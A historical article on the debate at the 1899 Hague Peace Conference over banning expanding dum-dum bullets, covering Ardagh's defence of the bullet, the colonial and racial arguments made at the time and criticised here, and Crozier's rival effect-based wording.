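# The 1899 Hague Peace Conference debate on expanding bullets (Declaration IV,3)

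## What was the 1899 conference, and why did it take up bullets?

The Hague Declaration concerning Expanding Bullets is an 1899 treaty whose parties promise not to use, in wars with one another, bullets that expand or flatten easily in the human body. It is the third of three declarations on weapons from the first Hague Peace Conference, hence its number, IV,3. An expanding bullet widens when it strikes a person, making a larger wound than a bullet that keeps its shape. The best-known example was the dum-dum, a rifle bullet that the British made at the Dum Dum arsenal near Calcutta for wars on the Indian frontier. The conference adopted the ban on 21 July 1899 against the votes of Britain and the United States, and Britain joined it in 1907. The delegates disagreed about how much injury an army needs to inflict to take an enemy out of the fight, and about whether a treaty should forbid a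 weapon by describing how it is built or the harm it does.

### The Tsar's invitation

On 24 August 1898, Count Mouravieff, the Russian foreign minister, handed the foreign ambassadors a note on behalf of Tsar Nicholas II at his weekly reception in St Petersburg. It proposed a conference on keeping the peace and limiting armaments. The Spectator's *News of the Week* for 3 September said the offer had "astonished the civilised world". Much of the note is about money. Mouravieff wrote that governments were spending hundreds of millions on engines of destruction that some new discovery would make worthless the next day (English text in Scott, 1915, *The Hague Conventions and Declarations of 1899 and 1907*).

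Russia was worried about having to match the quick-firing artillery that Germany and Austria-Hungary had recently acquired. Hull (1908), in *The Two Hague Conferences and Their Contributions to International Law*, traced the conference to talks in the summer of 1898 among Mouravieff, the war minister Kuropatkin and the finance minister Witte, who wanted to avoid replacing an antiquated type of gun with an expensive new one. Kuropatkin suggested a private arrangement with Austria-Hungary to put off the purchase. Russia could hardly make such a bargain without including Germany, Austria's ally, and the idea grew into a general conference.

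The size of the Russian army made the problem worse, because a new gun for so many soldiers would be very expensive. Econlib's *The Czar and Disarmament* reproduces figures that the Russian government's *Official Messenger* published after the note. They show that Russia had more than a million men under arms in peacetime at 772.5 million francs a year, while Germany had 585,000 men at 675 million francs. Russia was already spending more on its army than any other power, but only about two thirds as much per soldier as Germany.

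The guns explain why the proposal came in 1898, but not whether Nicholas himself wanted peace or only to save money. Hull saw no sufficient reason to doubt the Tsar's sincerity. Baker (2009), in *Hague Peace Conferences (1899 and 1907)*, notes that some writers see the proposal mainly as an attempt to escape the cost of keeping up with Britain and Germany, but adds that Nicholas was genuinely interested in the work of Ivan Bloch, a Polish banker who thought war was becoming useless as a tool of policy.

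A second circular, of 11 January 1899, set out a programme in eight points. The first four proposed a freeze on troop numbers and military budgets, a ban on new firearms and stronger powders, limits on powerful explosives and on dropping projectiles from balloons, and a ban on submarine torpedo boats and new warships with rams. The other four dealt with making war at sea less harsh, revising an unratified code of land warfare from 1874, and settling disputes by mediation and arbitration. Expanding bullets were not included, but the formal invitation was broader. In April, W. H. de Beaufort, the Dutch foreign minister, asked governments to discuss the Russian programme and "all other questions connected with the ideas" of the first note, excluding only political relations between states and the existing treaty order. A delegation could cite that clause to raise a weapon the Russians had not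 listed.

### How a proposal became a treaty

The conference met at The Hague from 18 May to 29 July 1899, in a former royal summer residence called the House in the Woods. Twenty-six states sent delegates: twenty from Europe, plus China, Japan, Persia, Siam, the United States and Mexico. Baker points out that no colony had its own delegation. The frontier tribes of India and the Sudanese, on whom the British had used the new bullets, had none either.

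The delegates divided the work among three commissions. The First Commission, under Auguste Beernaert of Belgium, took armaments and new weapons, and split into a military and a naval subcommission. According to Hull, Russian members usually explained a proposal in the subcommission, which rejected, accepted or amended it. A delegate serving as reporter then wrote up the result for the full commission, which debated it and sent its own report to the plenary, the whole conference, for a final vote. Each state had one vote at every level, however many delegates it had brought.

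The text on bullets went through all three stages between late May and 21 July, so the same men often made the same arguments two or three times, each time before a larger audience. The sessions were closed and held in French. The English quotations in Hull are therefore translations, some of them from speeches that the speakers had to put into French first.

Votes at the conference did not bind governments, which had until 31 December 1899 to sign each agreement separately under the Final Act. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) keeps the text of the Act online. Most of the proposed limits on weapons never reached the signing stage. The delegates agreed on no cap for armies or military budgets and no ban on new rifles, field guns, naval guns, torpedo boats or rams. They prohibited only expanding bullets, bombardment from balloons (for five years), and projectiles whose sole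 object was to spread asphyxiating gas.

### The ban of 1868

The delegates had a precedent for a treaty about bullets, and it too had begun with Russia. In 1863 the Russian army developed a bullet that exploded on hitting something hard, for blowing up enemy ammunition. A later version also exploded in soft material, including the human body. The Russian government feared that soldiers in combat would fire these bullets at people and not just at ammunition wagons, so in 1868 it brought the European powers together at St Petersburg to agree to give them up.

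In the St Petersburg Declaration, the parties renounce any projectile weighing less than 400 grams that explodes or carries fulminating or inflammable material. The weight limit separates bullets from artillery shells, which everyone meant to keep. The preamble gives a broad reason for this narrow rule. The signatories speak of fixing the point where the needs of war must give way to humanity (ICRC, *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*). They reasoned that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that putting men *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, is enough to achieve it. Arms that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men, or render their death inevitable" go beyond that aim.

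The declaration also has a reciprocity clause, which limits the promise to wars among the parties. As Garibian (2022) explains in *Pain, medicine and the monitoring of war violence*, this left explosive bullets lawful against states that had not signed and against the peoples of the colonies.

The rule of 1868 did not cover bullets that tear flesh by widening, because they contain no explosive, though the reason behind the rule might well condemn them. At Brussels in 1874, where governments tried to write a code for land warfare, the Swedish delegation proposed extending the ban to soft lead bullets because they spread in the body. The Prussian delegate answered that most continental armies used soft lead and that changing would cost too much. Within a generation those armies had replaced their soft lead bullets anyway, for reasons unrelated to humanitarian concerns.

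### From soft lead to the dum-dum

Until the later nineteenth century, the ordinary infantry bullet was a large piece of soft lead that tended to flatten when it hit a body. People did not think this needed a special name. Finabel (2026), a European organisation for cooperation among armies, therefore describes the British expanding bullet as a return to earlier practice.

Smokeless powder, which armies adopted from the 1880s, made plain soft-lead bullets obsolete. It drove a bullet harder than black powder did and left less residue in the barrel, so a rifle could fire a smaller bullet much faster. Smaller rounds flew flatter and farther, and a soldier could carry more of them. But a narrow bullet has to be long to keep a useful weight, and a long bullet tumbles unless it spins quickly, so gunmakers gave the spiral grooves inside the barrel a tighter twist. Soft lead forced into such grooves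 at high speed strips away instead of gripping them, so the makers enclosed the lead in an envelope of harder metal.

The jacket was meant to protect the barrel, but it also changed the wound. A fully jacketed bullet, with hard metal over its tip and sides, usually keeps its shape and may pass straight through soft flesh, leaving a narrow channel. The British version was the Mark II, fired by the Lee-Metford rifle. It was .303 of an inch across and had less than half the frontal area of the older Martini-Henry's .45-inch bullet.

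In 1895 a British and Indian force went to relieve a besieged garrison at Chitral, in the mountains of what is now northern Pakistan. Complaints from there reached the army that the rifle bullet lacked stopping power, the capacity to halt at once the person it hits. Garibian has examined the medical reports in the archives. In April a surgeon-captain named Hathaway attended the execution of a prisoner by six riflemen and examined the body. The holes were clean, the surrounding tissue was unhurt, and the bones looked drilled rather than broken. Hathaway called the rifle very humane, but wrote that "it is questionable whether it would stop a savage fanatical advance". In July the army asked the expedition's medical officers for reports, and they wrote that a man hit by the bullet could walk a considerable distance for treatment. Surgeon-Colonel Maunsell, the force's medical officer, thought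 the bullet was likely to kill if it struck the brain, the heart or a great vessel, but was not very effective in soft tissue.

This evidence was weaker than it looks. The Director-General of the Ordnance Factories came close to explaining why in August 1895, when he observed that the surgeons had examined only wounded men, because the Chitralis had apparently carried off their dead. Almost any bullet will look feeble if it is judged only by survivors. He also allowed that a man hit in certain places might stay on his feet whatever the bullet. But he then said that "savages" in a state of fanaticism were notoriously indifferent to suffering, and much of the writing of the time rests on that belief. George and Francis Younghusband stated as fact in their book on the campaign that "Asiatics" bore wounds far better than Europeans. The case for a new bullet therefore combined a real property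 of the Mark II, its narrow wound, with a theory about race that the surgeons' reports could not have established.

Lieutenant-Colonel Neville Bertie Clay, superintendent of the ammunition factory at Dum Dum, made the new bullet by having the tip of the .303 bullet's jacket filed off, which exposed a little of the lead core. On impact, the exposed lead spreads and the front of the bullet widens, so it cuts a broader path and gives up more of its energy inside the body. It may also break apart and scatter pieces of lead and jacket. Clay's staff tried the bullet on two bullocks, and a surgeon examined the carcasses. The ordnance factory at Woolwich, in England, achieved a similar effect with its Mark IV bullet, which had a small cavity in its head and opened around it on impact.

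Officers considered the bullet's legality from the beginning. The army's position was that it complied with the St Petersburg Declaration because it expanded and did not explode. Major-General Walker defended the bullet for frontier wars in a letter to the Government of India in December 1895, but he did not think that anyone should use an expanding bullet in "civilised warfare", or that it would be as necessary there. He had therefore conceded, four years before the conference, that using the bullet required special justification.

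### How the bullet became a diplomatic subject

British troops used expanding bullets on the north-west frontier of India in the later 1890s and in the Sudan in 1898. Finabel connects the bullets with the massacre at Omdurman that September, although artillery and machine guns also caused many of the deaths there. Newspapers carried reports of large, ragged wounds and shattered bone, and the issue soon came up in Parliament.

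Lord Stanley of Alderley raised the issue of dum-dum bullets in the House of Lords on 25 February 1898. His speech, recorded in Hansard, compared the wounds of two pipers of the Gordon Highlanders who had become popular heroes of the frontier fighting. An ordinary bullet had gone through Piper Milne's chest and lungs, and Milne had written to the papers that he would soon be well. Piper Findlater had been shot through both ankles with what Stanley said was a dum-dum, and people said the bones were pulp. Tribesmen had obtained some of the British ammunition. The comparison proves little about the bullets, since the two men were hit in different places, and the government said it had received no reports on Findlater's wounds.

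Stanley's legal argument was better. He said the powers had objected in 1868 to the wounds explosive bullets caused, not to the explosive itself, and that the new bullet made almost identical wounds. He thought it "only fit to be used for tigers". He dismissed the excuse that the Afridis, a frontier people, had never signed the convention, and he warned that every continental army would copy the bullet and fire it at British soldiers. The Earl of Onslow replied briefly for the India Office. He said that the bullets were "not explosive at all", that their use violated neither the letter nor the spirit of any convention, and that nobody had asked the government for special permission because none was required.

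The dispute became international two months later, in April 1898, when Paul von Bruns, a professor of surgery at Tübingen who had been running firing trials, told the German Surgical Society that the dum-dum was brutally inhumane. British army doctors replied in the *British Medical Journal*, and Garibian shows that their position was awkward. Major Stevenson thought critics had exaggerated the damage, but he could not play it down very far without making the bullet seem pointless. He admitted that a dum-dum that broke up tore the soft parts more, and added that "for this it was invented". J. B. Hamilton defended the bullet as lawful but was careful not to recommend it for European wars, claiming that a wounded white man was ready to leave the field while "the savage, like the tiger," would fight on.

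Some of the critics shared that distinction. According to the surgeon Alex Ogston, von Bruns had expressly avoided condemning the dum-dum in wars with "barbarous races" and wanted to keep such bullets out of Europe. Friedrich von Esmarch, a well-known surgeon at Kiel, appealed to the delegates at The Hague for a ban but conceded that the bullet might be excusable against enemies who gave no quarter. A good part of the outcry therefore came from fear for European soldiers rather than sympathy for the Afridis or the Sudanese.

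By the time the conference opened, the dum-dum was notorious. Britain was the only power at The Hague that depended on such a bullet, so a ban would have little effect on the others. When the military subcommission began its meetings on 26 May and turned to new weapons, Colonel Künzli of Switzerland asked whether it might be right to prohibit projectiles that aggravate wounds and increase suffering, and he gave the dum-dum as his example. General den Beer Poortugael of the Netherlands went further, saying that his government had instructed him to demand a formal prohibition. He described a bullet with a soft point and a hard jacket that made a small entry wound and an enormous exit wound, and he called the wounds incurable. He argued that war did not require this, because it was enough to make a soldier temporarily unfit for service without mutilating him. Beernaert, in the chair, told the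 delegates that they needed a definite proposal to achieve anything practical, and asked Künzli to bring one to the next meeting.

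## How did Ardagh defend the dum-dum, and how was he answered?

Major-General Sir John Ardagh, head of military intelligence at the War Office, had to answer Künzli and den Beer Poortugael. Before the conference he had drafted a War Office paper opposing every limit on weapons in the Russian programme. One of his reasons was that a small British army could hold a large empire only with better weapons than the peoples it fought. In his brief first reply, on 26 May, he said, according to Hull, that people were mistaken about the dum-dum's effects and that it was an ordinary projectile. That is hard to reconcile with his argument five days later that Britain needed special bullets because ordinary ones did not stop certain enemies.

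### From Künzli's draft to the final sentence

At the next meeting Künzli brought the text Beernaert had asked for. It would have forbidden infantry bullets with a perforated or filed jacket tip, and bullets that could not pass straight through the body because they were hollow or had a soft lead filling. The wording covered both British bullets, the filed dum-dum and the hollow-headed Mark IV.

Colonel Gilinsky of Russia offered a different text at the same meeting, and it became the treaty after General Mounier of France amended it. In the operative sentence, the parties agree to abstain from bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body", such as those with a hard envelope that "does not entirely cover the core or is pierced with incisions" (Coupland and Loye, 2003, *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets*).

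Künzli had mainly listed ways of making a bullet. Gilinsky's text starts with what the bullet does in the body and uses "such as" to introduce the construction as an example, so a bullet can break the rule without matching the example. The Mark IV's makers turned the envelope down over the cavity, so it was arguable whether the core was uncovered, but the bullet opened on impact, which the general words forbid. The text does not define "easily", and read literally it also covers the plain lead bullets that every European army had fired a generation earlier.

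Most delegations accepted the text at once, and the British took it away to consider.

### The argument from "savage" war

When the subcommission voted on 31 May, Ardagh explained that he opposed the ban because he wanted freedom to use effective bullets against "savage" peoples. He said that in civilised warfare a soldier hit by a small bullet goes off to the ambulance and advances no farther, but that a "savage" hit two or three times keeps coming and cuts off your head before you have time to explain that he is violating the decisions of the Hague Conference.

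Arthur Raffalovich, a Russian councillor of state, replied that the distinction was contrary to the humanitarian spirit of the age. He said that both kinds of enemy were men and deserved the same treatment. Beernaert, who was presiding, added that he believed he spoke for the subcommission in refusing to distinguish between enemies in battle.

This was a good answer to Ardagh's moral claim, but neither man asked for evidence of his factual claim that Asians and Africans fought on with wounds that would stop a European. Their principle went further than the treaty they were helping to write, because its reciprocity clause left the people Ardagh was talking about unprotected.

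Ardagh had also conceded, awkwardly for his case, that a small jacketed bullet was enough to send a European soldier to the ambulance. If so, Britain did not need an expanding bullet in Europe and would lose nothing from a ban confined to wars among the signatories.

### The argument from stopping power

On 22 June the text came before the full First Commission, and Ardagh read a prepared address. Frederick Holls, a member of the American delegation, prints it at length in *The Peace Conference at the Hague* (1900). Ardagh dropped the word "savage" and asked for a bullet that would stop any man it hit and put him out of the fight immediately, without useless suffering. He said that Britain accepted the principles of St Petersburg in letter and spirit but objected to putting technical details of construction into a treaty.

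Ardagh offered two pieces of evidence that the fully jacketed bullet was too weak. In one of the small wars in India, a man pierced five times by such bullets still walked a considerable distance to an English hospital to have his wounds dressed. At Omdurman, most of the wounded Dervishes who escaped had been hit by the small English bullets, while the larger Remington and Martini bullets of the Egyptian army had been enough to disable a man.

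Neither example quite supports Ardagh's case. The man in India was walking to a hospital and the Dervishes were running away, so they had survived but had left the fight, which is all that the St Petersburg Declaration treats as necessary. The Omdurman comparison, like the Chitral reports, is flawed because it is based on survivors. A useful comparison would require knowing how many men each kind of bullet hit, at what range and in what part of the body.

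Ardagh told the delegates that the Indian arsenal had made the dum-dum to meet the need these cases revealed. But the dum-dum was already notorious by the time of the battle of Omdurman, and British troops in the Sudan had expanding bullets. If some of the "small English bullets" in his Omdurman example were expanding, the example counts against expanding bullets as well.

Ardagh's argument from calibre was better. He gave the diameter of the old round musket ball as 20 millimetres, the Enfield bullet as 14, the Martini as 12 and the Lee-Metford as 8. The area that a round-fronted bullet presents to the body grows with the square of its diameter, so the comparison is easy to check:

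- Against the Martini, (8/12)² is 0.44. Ardagh said about one half.
- Against the musket ball, (8/20)² is 0.16. Ardagh said one sixth.

Both figures are fair, and the first slightly understates his case. An 8-millimetre bullet would have to widen by half to present the same area as the Martini's. Ardagh claimed that the dum-dum widened less than that. He said the bare lead produced "a certain extension or convexity of the point", and a shock greater than that of the fully jacketed bullet but smaller than that of the Enfield, Snider or Martini.

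But a wound depends on more than the bullet's area. The energy a bullet carries is half its mass times the square of its speed, and the new rifles fired bullets at much higher speeds than the old ones. The surgeon Alex Ogston, who was defending the British bullet, considered weight and velocity the main destructive forces. If he was right, we cannot judge from diameters alone how much shock the Lee-Metford had lost.

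Ardagh also said, wrongly, that nobody had ever objected to the older bullets on humanitarian grounds. The Swedes had done so at Brussels in 1874.

None of this came up in the commission. Hull reports that delegates objected to the alternative British and American wordings as too vague, even vaguer than the declaration of 1868, and the majority kept its text. Holls complained that no one tried to answer the British and American arguments on their merits. He was hardly neutral, but he seems to have been right about the wound evidence, since neither he nor Hull records any delegate questioning the case of the man with five wounds or the figures from Omdurman.

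### The Tübingen bullet

Ardagh spent much of his address on von Bruns's firing trials at Tübingen. Von Bruns had fired soft-nosed bullets into animal carcasses and published the results in a surgical journal in 1898. Ardagh called the wounds frightful and agreed that the bullet behaved in a certain sense like an explosive one, but he objected that it differed from the dum-dum. The test bullet's lead point stuck out beyond the jacket by about the bullet's own diameter, while the dum-dum left only a small piece of the core bare.

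Ogston made the same criticism. He identified the Tübingen projectiles as German-made soft-nosed Mauser bullets, and thought they differed too much from the dum-dum for von Bruns's conclusions to apply to it. Other British writers said the projectiles were of a kind that big-game hunters used in East Africa. On 24 June the Spectator agreed, calling the experiments "entirely misleading".

Ardagh's criticism of the Tübingen trials is sound. The bullet tested there had more exposed lead than the dum-dum and so expanded more, which means the trials don't show how severe dum-dum wounds were. Ardagh went further and claimed that the dum-dum's bad reputation in Europe came entirely from confusion between the two bullets, but Lord Stanley had attacked the dum-dum in the House of Lords two months before von Bruns addressed the German surgeons.

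Other medical evidence suggests that the dum-dum and similar bullets made worse wounds than a fully jacketed bullet, even if they were not as destructive as the one at Tübingen. Stevenson, the army doctor who thought the critics had exaggerated, described how pieces of the core and jagged strips of the envelope scattered through the wound and later caused surgical complications. He thought the destruction could be extreme in the large cavities of the body. An article in the Red Cross societies' bulletin in 1899 reported that hollowed bullets deformed more easily than others and caused more severe fractures at ranges of up to 600 metres. In 1901 the surgeon Cuthbert Wallace wrote that the entry wound of an expanding bullet looked ordinary, but that a finger put into it often entered a larger, irregular cavity with the ends of broken bone sticking into it.

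Several surgeons, however, doubted that the jacket mattered as much as the delegates supposed. Clinton Dent pointed out in 1900 that any fast bullet could sometimes have an explosive effect. Ogston thought all the modern small-calibre bullets so cruel that it made little difference whether one broke up somewhat more than another. But if the ordinary small bullet already made terrible wounds, Ardagh's complaint that it was too gentle is harder to believe.

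The best evidence would have been a direct comparison of the dum-dum with the Mark II and the Martini. The British had carried out experiments, and Ardagh mentioned that the Secretary of State for India had promised on 5 June to give the reports to the House of Commons. But Ardagh quoted no results from them at The Hague. When the matter reached the plenary in July, Gilinsky said that two wars had shown the bullet's cruelty and that it resembled the one at Tübingen, but he gave no facts to support either claim.

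### The meeting of 8 July

In London, it was unclear whether Ardagh had spoken for the government. Hansard records that on 27 June John Dillon asked Arthur Balfour whether Ardagh had authority to present his paper as the view ministers still held. Events at The Hague soon settled the question.

On 8 July Jonkheer van Karnebeek, the Dutch delegate who was writing the First Commission's report, met the British privately at the Hotel des Indes to seek unanimity. Ardagh attended with Sir Henry Howard, Colonel à Court and Lord Pauncefote, who led the delegation. Holls summarises Ardagh's account of the conversation.

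Van Karnebeek suggested adding the ban to the St Petersburg Declaration as additional articles. Since that agreement bound only the states that had joined it, he said, the ban would not apply to the "savage warfare" in which Britain and others were often engaged. Britain could keep using whatever stopped a charge in those wars and would be in the same position as everyone else in Europe. He was now offering Britain, as an inducement to sign, the distinction between "savage" and European wars that Raffalovich and Beernaert had rejected in open session.

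Van Karnebeek also made a military argument. Expanding bullets have more stopping power but penetrate less, and Dutch troops in colonial wars valued penetration. They were quite satisfied with their fully jacketed bullets, which reached enemies sheltering in jungle or behind stockades. This was the most direct answer anyone gave to Ardagh, because it came from another colonial power with experience of the same type of bullet. However, van Karnebeek was trying to win a signature and may have overstated the Dutch army's satisfaction. A bullet that suits fighting against stockades may also not suit fighting against a massed rush.

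Pauncefote refused because his instructions did not allow him to accept a text that condemned bullets British experts considered free of unnecessary cruelty. Ardagh said that responsible officers had found that the jacketed bullet could not stop "a charge of cavalry or a rush of fanatics". He added that the army was not fully satisfied with the modified bullets either and meant to keep experimenting. The British would accept any of several general wordings, including the American one proposed by Captain Crozier, but probably not the majority's text, even with van Karnebeek's limits.

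Howard then suggested that the report record disagreement about the text but agreement on the humanitarian principle. Van Karnebeek answered that as reporter he had to give prominence to the majority's vote. Pauncefote promised to pass the Dutch suggestions to London but held out no hope. He said that technical details of construction might be extremely embarrassing, then or later, to those working on the problem.

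### The declaration on the Mark IV

Pauncefote announced at the plenary on 21 July that he would submit a written declaration for the minutes. He withdrew the request after the conference had acted, so the fullest official defence of the British bullets never entered the record. The government printed the declaration in a Blue Book, a volume of official papers, and Holls reproduces it.

In this declaration the government defended the Mark IV, which Ardagh had left out of his address. It explained that after Chitral a committee had investigated how to give the small bullet the stopping effect of a larger one and had recommended two designs. The government rejected the design that made the more severe wounds and adopted the other, the Mark IV, which it judged to have the minimum effect necessary. Like the Mark IV, the Snider bullet had a cavity in its head, and British troops were using it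 in 1868, when the powers met at St Petersburg and raised no objection.

The Snider was a fair precedent, since it is hard to argue that the powers of 1868 meant to condemn a feature of a well-known service bullet without mentioning it. But the government also argued that the new bullets wounded no more severely than the old large ones, which does not settle whether such wounds were necessary. Armies had accepted those wounds when they had no other kind of bullet, and the question in 1899 was whether the newer kind they now had was enough to stop an enemy.

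The declaration also seems inconsistent with Ardagh's statement in June that the English army used the fully jacketed bullet. The government now wrote that it had deliberately adopted the Mark IV and that stopping power was "absolutely essential" in bullets used by Her Majesty's troops. It did not limit this requirement to India or Africa.

### Did Britain want the bullet for Europe?

Britain may have opposed the ban because its army wanted to be able to fire expanding bullets at European soldiers. The usual explanation, which takes Ardagh's speech of 31 May at face value, is that Britain wanted them for colonial wars. But on 8 July van Karnebeek offered the same kind of reciprocity clause that Britain had insisted on before signing the 1868 ban on explosive bullets. If colonial war had been the only concern, Britain had little legal reason to turn the offer down.

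Ardagh came close to admitting this in a memorandum that Pauncefote sent to Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, on 15 June. He wrote that there was some reason to doubt whether the present English bullet met the requirements of "even civilized warfare". Otherwise he would have been content to add the restriction to the St Petersburg Declaration, because "savage warfare" would then have fallen outside it. He had therefore considered van Karnebeek's solution more than three weeks before van Karnebeek proposed it, and had rejected it because he doubted the bullet was adequate for war in Europe. He had also privately abandoned his claim of 31 May that a small bullet was enough for a civilised soldier.

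His remark about cavalry on 8 July supports the same conclusion, though less strongly, since the Mahdists in the Sudan had horsemen too. The Mark IV also supports it, because Woolwich made it for the whole British army and not just for the Indian frontier.

Britain had other reasons to refuse a ban that exempted colonial wars. A treaty signed by most of the world could make the bullets disreputable even where it did not legally apply, and a British officer acknowledged in 1907 that the declaration had led the government to abandon them before Britain signed. Supplying an army with one bullet for Europe and another for the empire would also have been troublesome. J. B. Hamilton and Arthur Barker had dismissed the idea of separate weapons for "savage" enemies as absurd. If soldiers carried the same cartridges everywhere, a rule for European wars would in practice also determine what they fired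 in colonial ones.

It therefore seems too strong to say that Britain opposed the ban simply to use dum-dums in Europe. Colonial fighting had produced the bullet and supplied nearly all the battlefield evidence in its favour. But the memorandum is hard to dismiss, because Ardagh was the delegation's military expert, was writing privately to his own government, and gave the needs of European war as his reason for rejecting the compromise. It is less certain that ministers shared that reason. The reason Pauncefote gave on 8 July was that his instructions did not let him accept the condemnation of a British bullet.

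## What did Crozier propose instead, and why was it never put to a vote?

Ardagh's only open ally was Captain William Crozier, an ordnance officer and the American delegation's army expert. Crozier objected to how the majority had written the rule, but he did not want an expanding bullet. He told the conference that the United States was satisfied with its jacketed bullet, which was of the same class as those in common use, and had no intention of using any bullet the majority's text forbade.

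### The American view of inventions

The Americans had come to The Hague doubtful about treaty limits on new weapons. White (1912) summarises the State Department's instructions in *The First Hague Conference*, the diary he kept as head of the delegation. The department doubted that making wars less destructive would make them rarer, and it thought the case for "restraining the inventive genius of our people" was far from clear. It also told the delegates to give earnest support to practicable proposals for relieving the wounded. These instructions gave no clear guidance on a ban on a cruel bullet, which would both restrict a weapon and reduce suffering.

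Early in the debates on rifles, Crozier said that his government did not think limits on military inventions helped world peace. Most of the great powers voted as if they agreed. When the subcommission considered a ban on automatic rifles, the United States, Germany, Austria-Hungary, Britain and Italy opposed it, France abstained, and Russia was the only great power in favour.

In the debate on bullets, as in others, Crozier worried that a rule against one design might shut out a better one. In the debate on gunpowder, he pointed out that a stronger powder might burn at a lower temperature and so wear out rifles more slowly, which would save money, as Russia wanted. He supported a ban on dropping explosives from balloons because the balloons of 1899 could not drop them accurately, but he had the ban limited to five years in case later machines could.

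### A ban by effect

Crozier proposed his own wording to the First Commission on 22 June, after Ardagh's address. His text would have forbidden bullets that inflict "wounds of useless cruelty", such as explosive bullets, and in general every kind that "exceeds the limit necessary for placing a man immediately hors de combat".

The majority's sentence banned bullets according to how they were built or behaved. Crozier's would have banned any bullet, whatever its design, that made a wound worse than it needed to be. Hull records that the Austrian delegation had already proposed in the subcommission a general ban on unnecessarily cruel bullets.

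The word "immediately" makes a large difference. Holls leaves it out when he tells the story, but it appears in Crozier's 31 July report to his delegation, which Holls prints as an appendix. Without the word, the text would forbid any bullet crueller than a jacketed one that sends a man walking to hospital. Adding it lets an army use a bullet that wounds more severely if the jacketed one is too weak to stop him at once. Crozier had in effect adopted Ardagh's standard of stopping power, which helps to explain why the British could accept his text.

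The First Commission adopted its own sentence without voting on Crozier's. The Americans thought this left a most unsatisfactory record, because they appeared to have opposed a humanitarian measure when they had offered one they considered better. Crozier therefore proposed his text again, on the delegation's behalf, at the plenary on 21 July.

### The speech of 21 July

Crozier began by agreeing with Colonel Gilinsky, the Russian delegate, that the object of war is to put men *hors de combat*. He said a rule should forbid everything crueller than that object requires and nothing else. He had three objections to the majority's text.

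Crozier complained that the majority's text forbade every expanding bullet, including one that merely widened evenly. The conference had refused to limit the calibre of rifles, so armies might well adopt smaller ones for flatter flight and lighter ammunition, and would then need to make up for a weaker shock. If an army moved from an 8-millimetre bullet to a 6-millimetre one, the new bullet would present (6/8)², or 56 per cent, of the old one's area. If it widened evenly to 8 millimetres on impact, it would make up the loss and might do no more harm than the bullet it replaced, but the majority's text would still forbid it. Crozier said that the article really prohibited the smaller rifle rather than a needlessly cruel bullet.

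But Crozier had no such bullet to show. The expanding bullets of 1899 could break up in the wound instead of widening evenly. Crozier asked Gilinsky whether, as a military man, he would declare it impossible to make a bullet that expanded without being irregular and needlessly cruel. Holls records no answer. The majority did not have to prove it impossible, because a party could withdraw from the declaration on a year's notice if its army invented a humane expanding bullet.

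His second objection was that the text might push armies towards crueller bullets, because it banned even widening, which Crozier thought the most humane way to add shock. An officer who had to restore shock to a small bullet would look for a gap in the prohibitions. He could avoid the forbidden construction by covering the lead with a jacket too thin to hold it. He could avoid the whole forbidden class with a bullet whose point turned aside on entering the body, so that it tumbled, or with one that tore the flesh without changing shape.

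The thin jacket is a poor example because a bullet with one would still expand easily, which the sentence's general wording forbids however the bullet is made. But the tumbling bullet does fall outside the ban, because it neither expands nor flattens.

Crozier's last objection was that the conference was condemning the dum-dum without evidence. He said he had no commission to defend it and knew only what he had heard in the debates. The only alleged evidence was the Tübingen experiments, and Ardagh had had to bring those up himself to deny that they applied. Crozier insisted that his own text did not exempt the dum-dum, which would be prohibited if someone could make a case against it. He also thought an unproved condemnation would do harm, because a public that might have turned against a cruel weapon on good evidence could instead rally to it out of national feeling.

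The two texts would have treated the main kinds of bullet as follows:

| Bullet | Majority's text | Crozier's text |
|---|---|---|
| Fully jacketed, keeps its shape | Allowed | Allowed unless its wounds exceed what is necessary |
| Dum-dum | Forbidden | Forbidden if its wounds exceed what is necessary |
| Small bullet that widens evenly | Forbidden if it widens easily | Allowed if it only restores the necessary shock |
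| Jacketed bullet that tumbles | Allowed | Forbidden if its wounds exceed what is necessary |

Most of the entries in the last column depend on an "if", and the majority's best reply concerned exactly that.

### The majority's reply

Gilinsky and General den Beer Poortugael of the Netherlands protested that the article did not mention the dum-dum and that nobody had intended it to. Crozier then read aloud from den Beer Poortugael's report, which recorded the Dutch government's instruction to demand a ban on dum-dum bullets by name. The denials may have been meant to spare Britain a public condemnation, but they were not credible. *Hague Declaration (IV,3) concerning Expanding Bullets, 1899*, an online legal record at lagen.nu, describes the Declaration as "aimed at the Dum-Dum bullet".

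Holls called the replies "singularly ineffective" and mentioned only these denials and a point of procedure. He left out a further argument by den Beer Poortugael, that small-calibre rifles were sufficient to stop an attacking enemy, for which *Against the laws of humanity* (Chas, 2026) cites the conference proceedings. If den Beer Poortugael was right, no army needed an expanding bullet for the rifles it already had, but his argument does not address the still smaller calibres that worried Crozier.

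The majority's stronger reply, already made in the First Commission, was that a general formula was vaguer than the declaration of 1868. That declaration stated its principle only in the preamble, and its binding rule depended partly on a projectile's weight, which anyone could measure. Crozier's proposal made the principle the entire rule. Applying it would require knowing how much injury it takes to stop a man and how much a given bullet inflicts, and soldiers and surgeons had been arguing about both for more than a year.

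His text also named nobody to settle disputes, so in practice each army would have judged its own bullets. Britain, for example, could have signed the American text and gone on making the Mark IV, because its government already held that the bullet did no more than was necessary. Crozier suggested that critics present their evidence to the government accused of using a cruel bullet and try to win over its public, but that government would still have made the decision.

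Crozier answered that his text was much more restrictive than the majority's, which touched the principle "at one point only". His text did have the wider scope, since it covered every bullet and the majority's covered only one class. But a wider rule may restrain armies less if each army can judge its own compliance.

The majority was not entirely consistent about future weapons, however. When Gilinsky proposed in the First Commission to ban new weapons based on chemistry or electricity, Colonel von Schwarzhoff of Germany objected that the delegates should not commit themselves to ignoring "more humane methods which may be invented in the future". The commission agreed and dropped the subject. Crozier was making much the same argument about bullets. The delegates could fairly have replied that armies had already fired expanding bullets at people, while the chemical and electrical weapons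 were still largely imaginary, but neither Holls nor Hull reports that anyone did.

### Two votes on procedure

White tried to save the American proposal by moving to send the whole subject back to the First Commission. According to his diary, he wanted a single article combining the majority's rule with Crozier's general principle that a bullet should not make a wound more cruel than necessary. This was sensible, because the specific rule would have been easy to check and the general one would have given critics grounds to object to a bullet that tumbled. The combined article would probably not have won Britain's support, since Britain objected to any technical details of construction, and it would not have permitted the evenly widening bullet that Crozier wanted to protect.

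With eight days left, the conference rejected White's motion by 20 votes to 5. The United States, Britain, Denmark, Greece and Portugal voted for it, and Luxembourg did not vote. Austria-Hungary, which had proposed a general wording of its own in May, voted against it.

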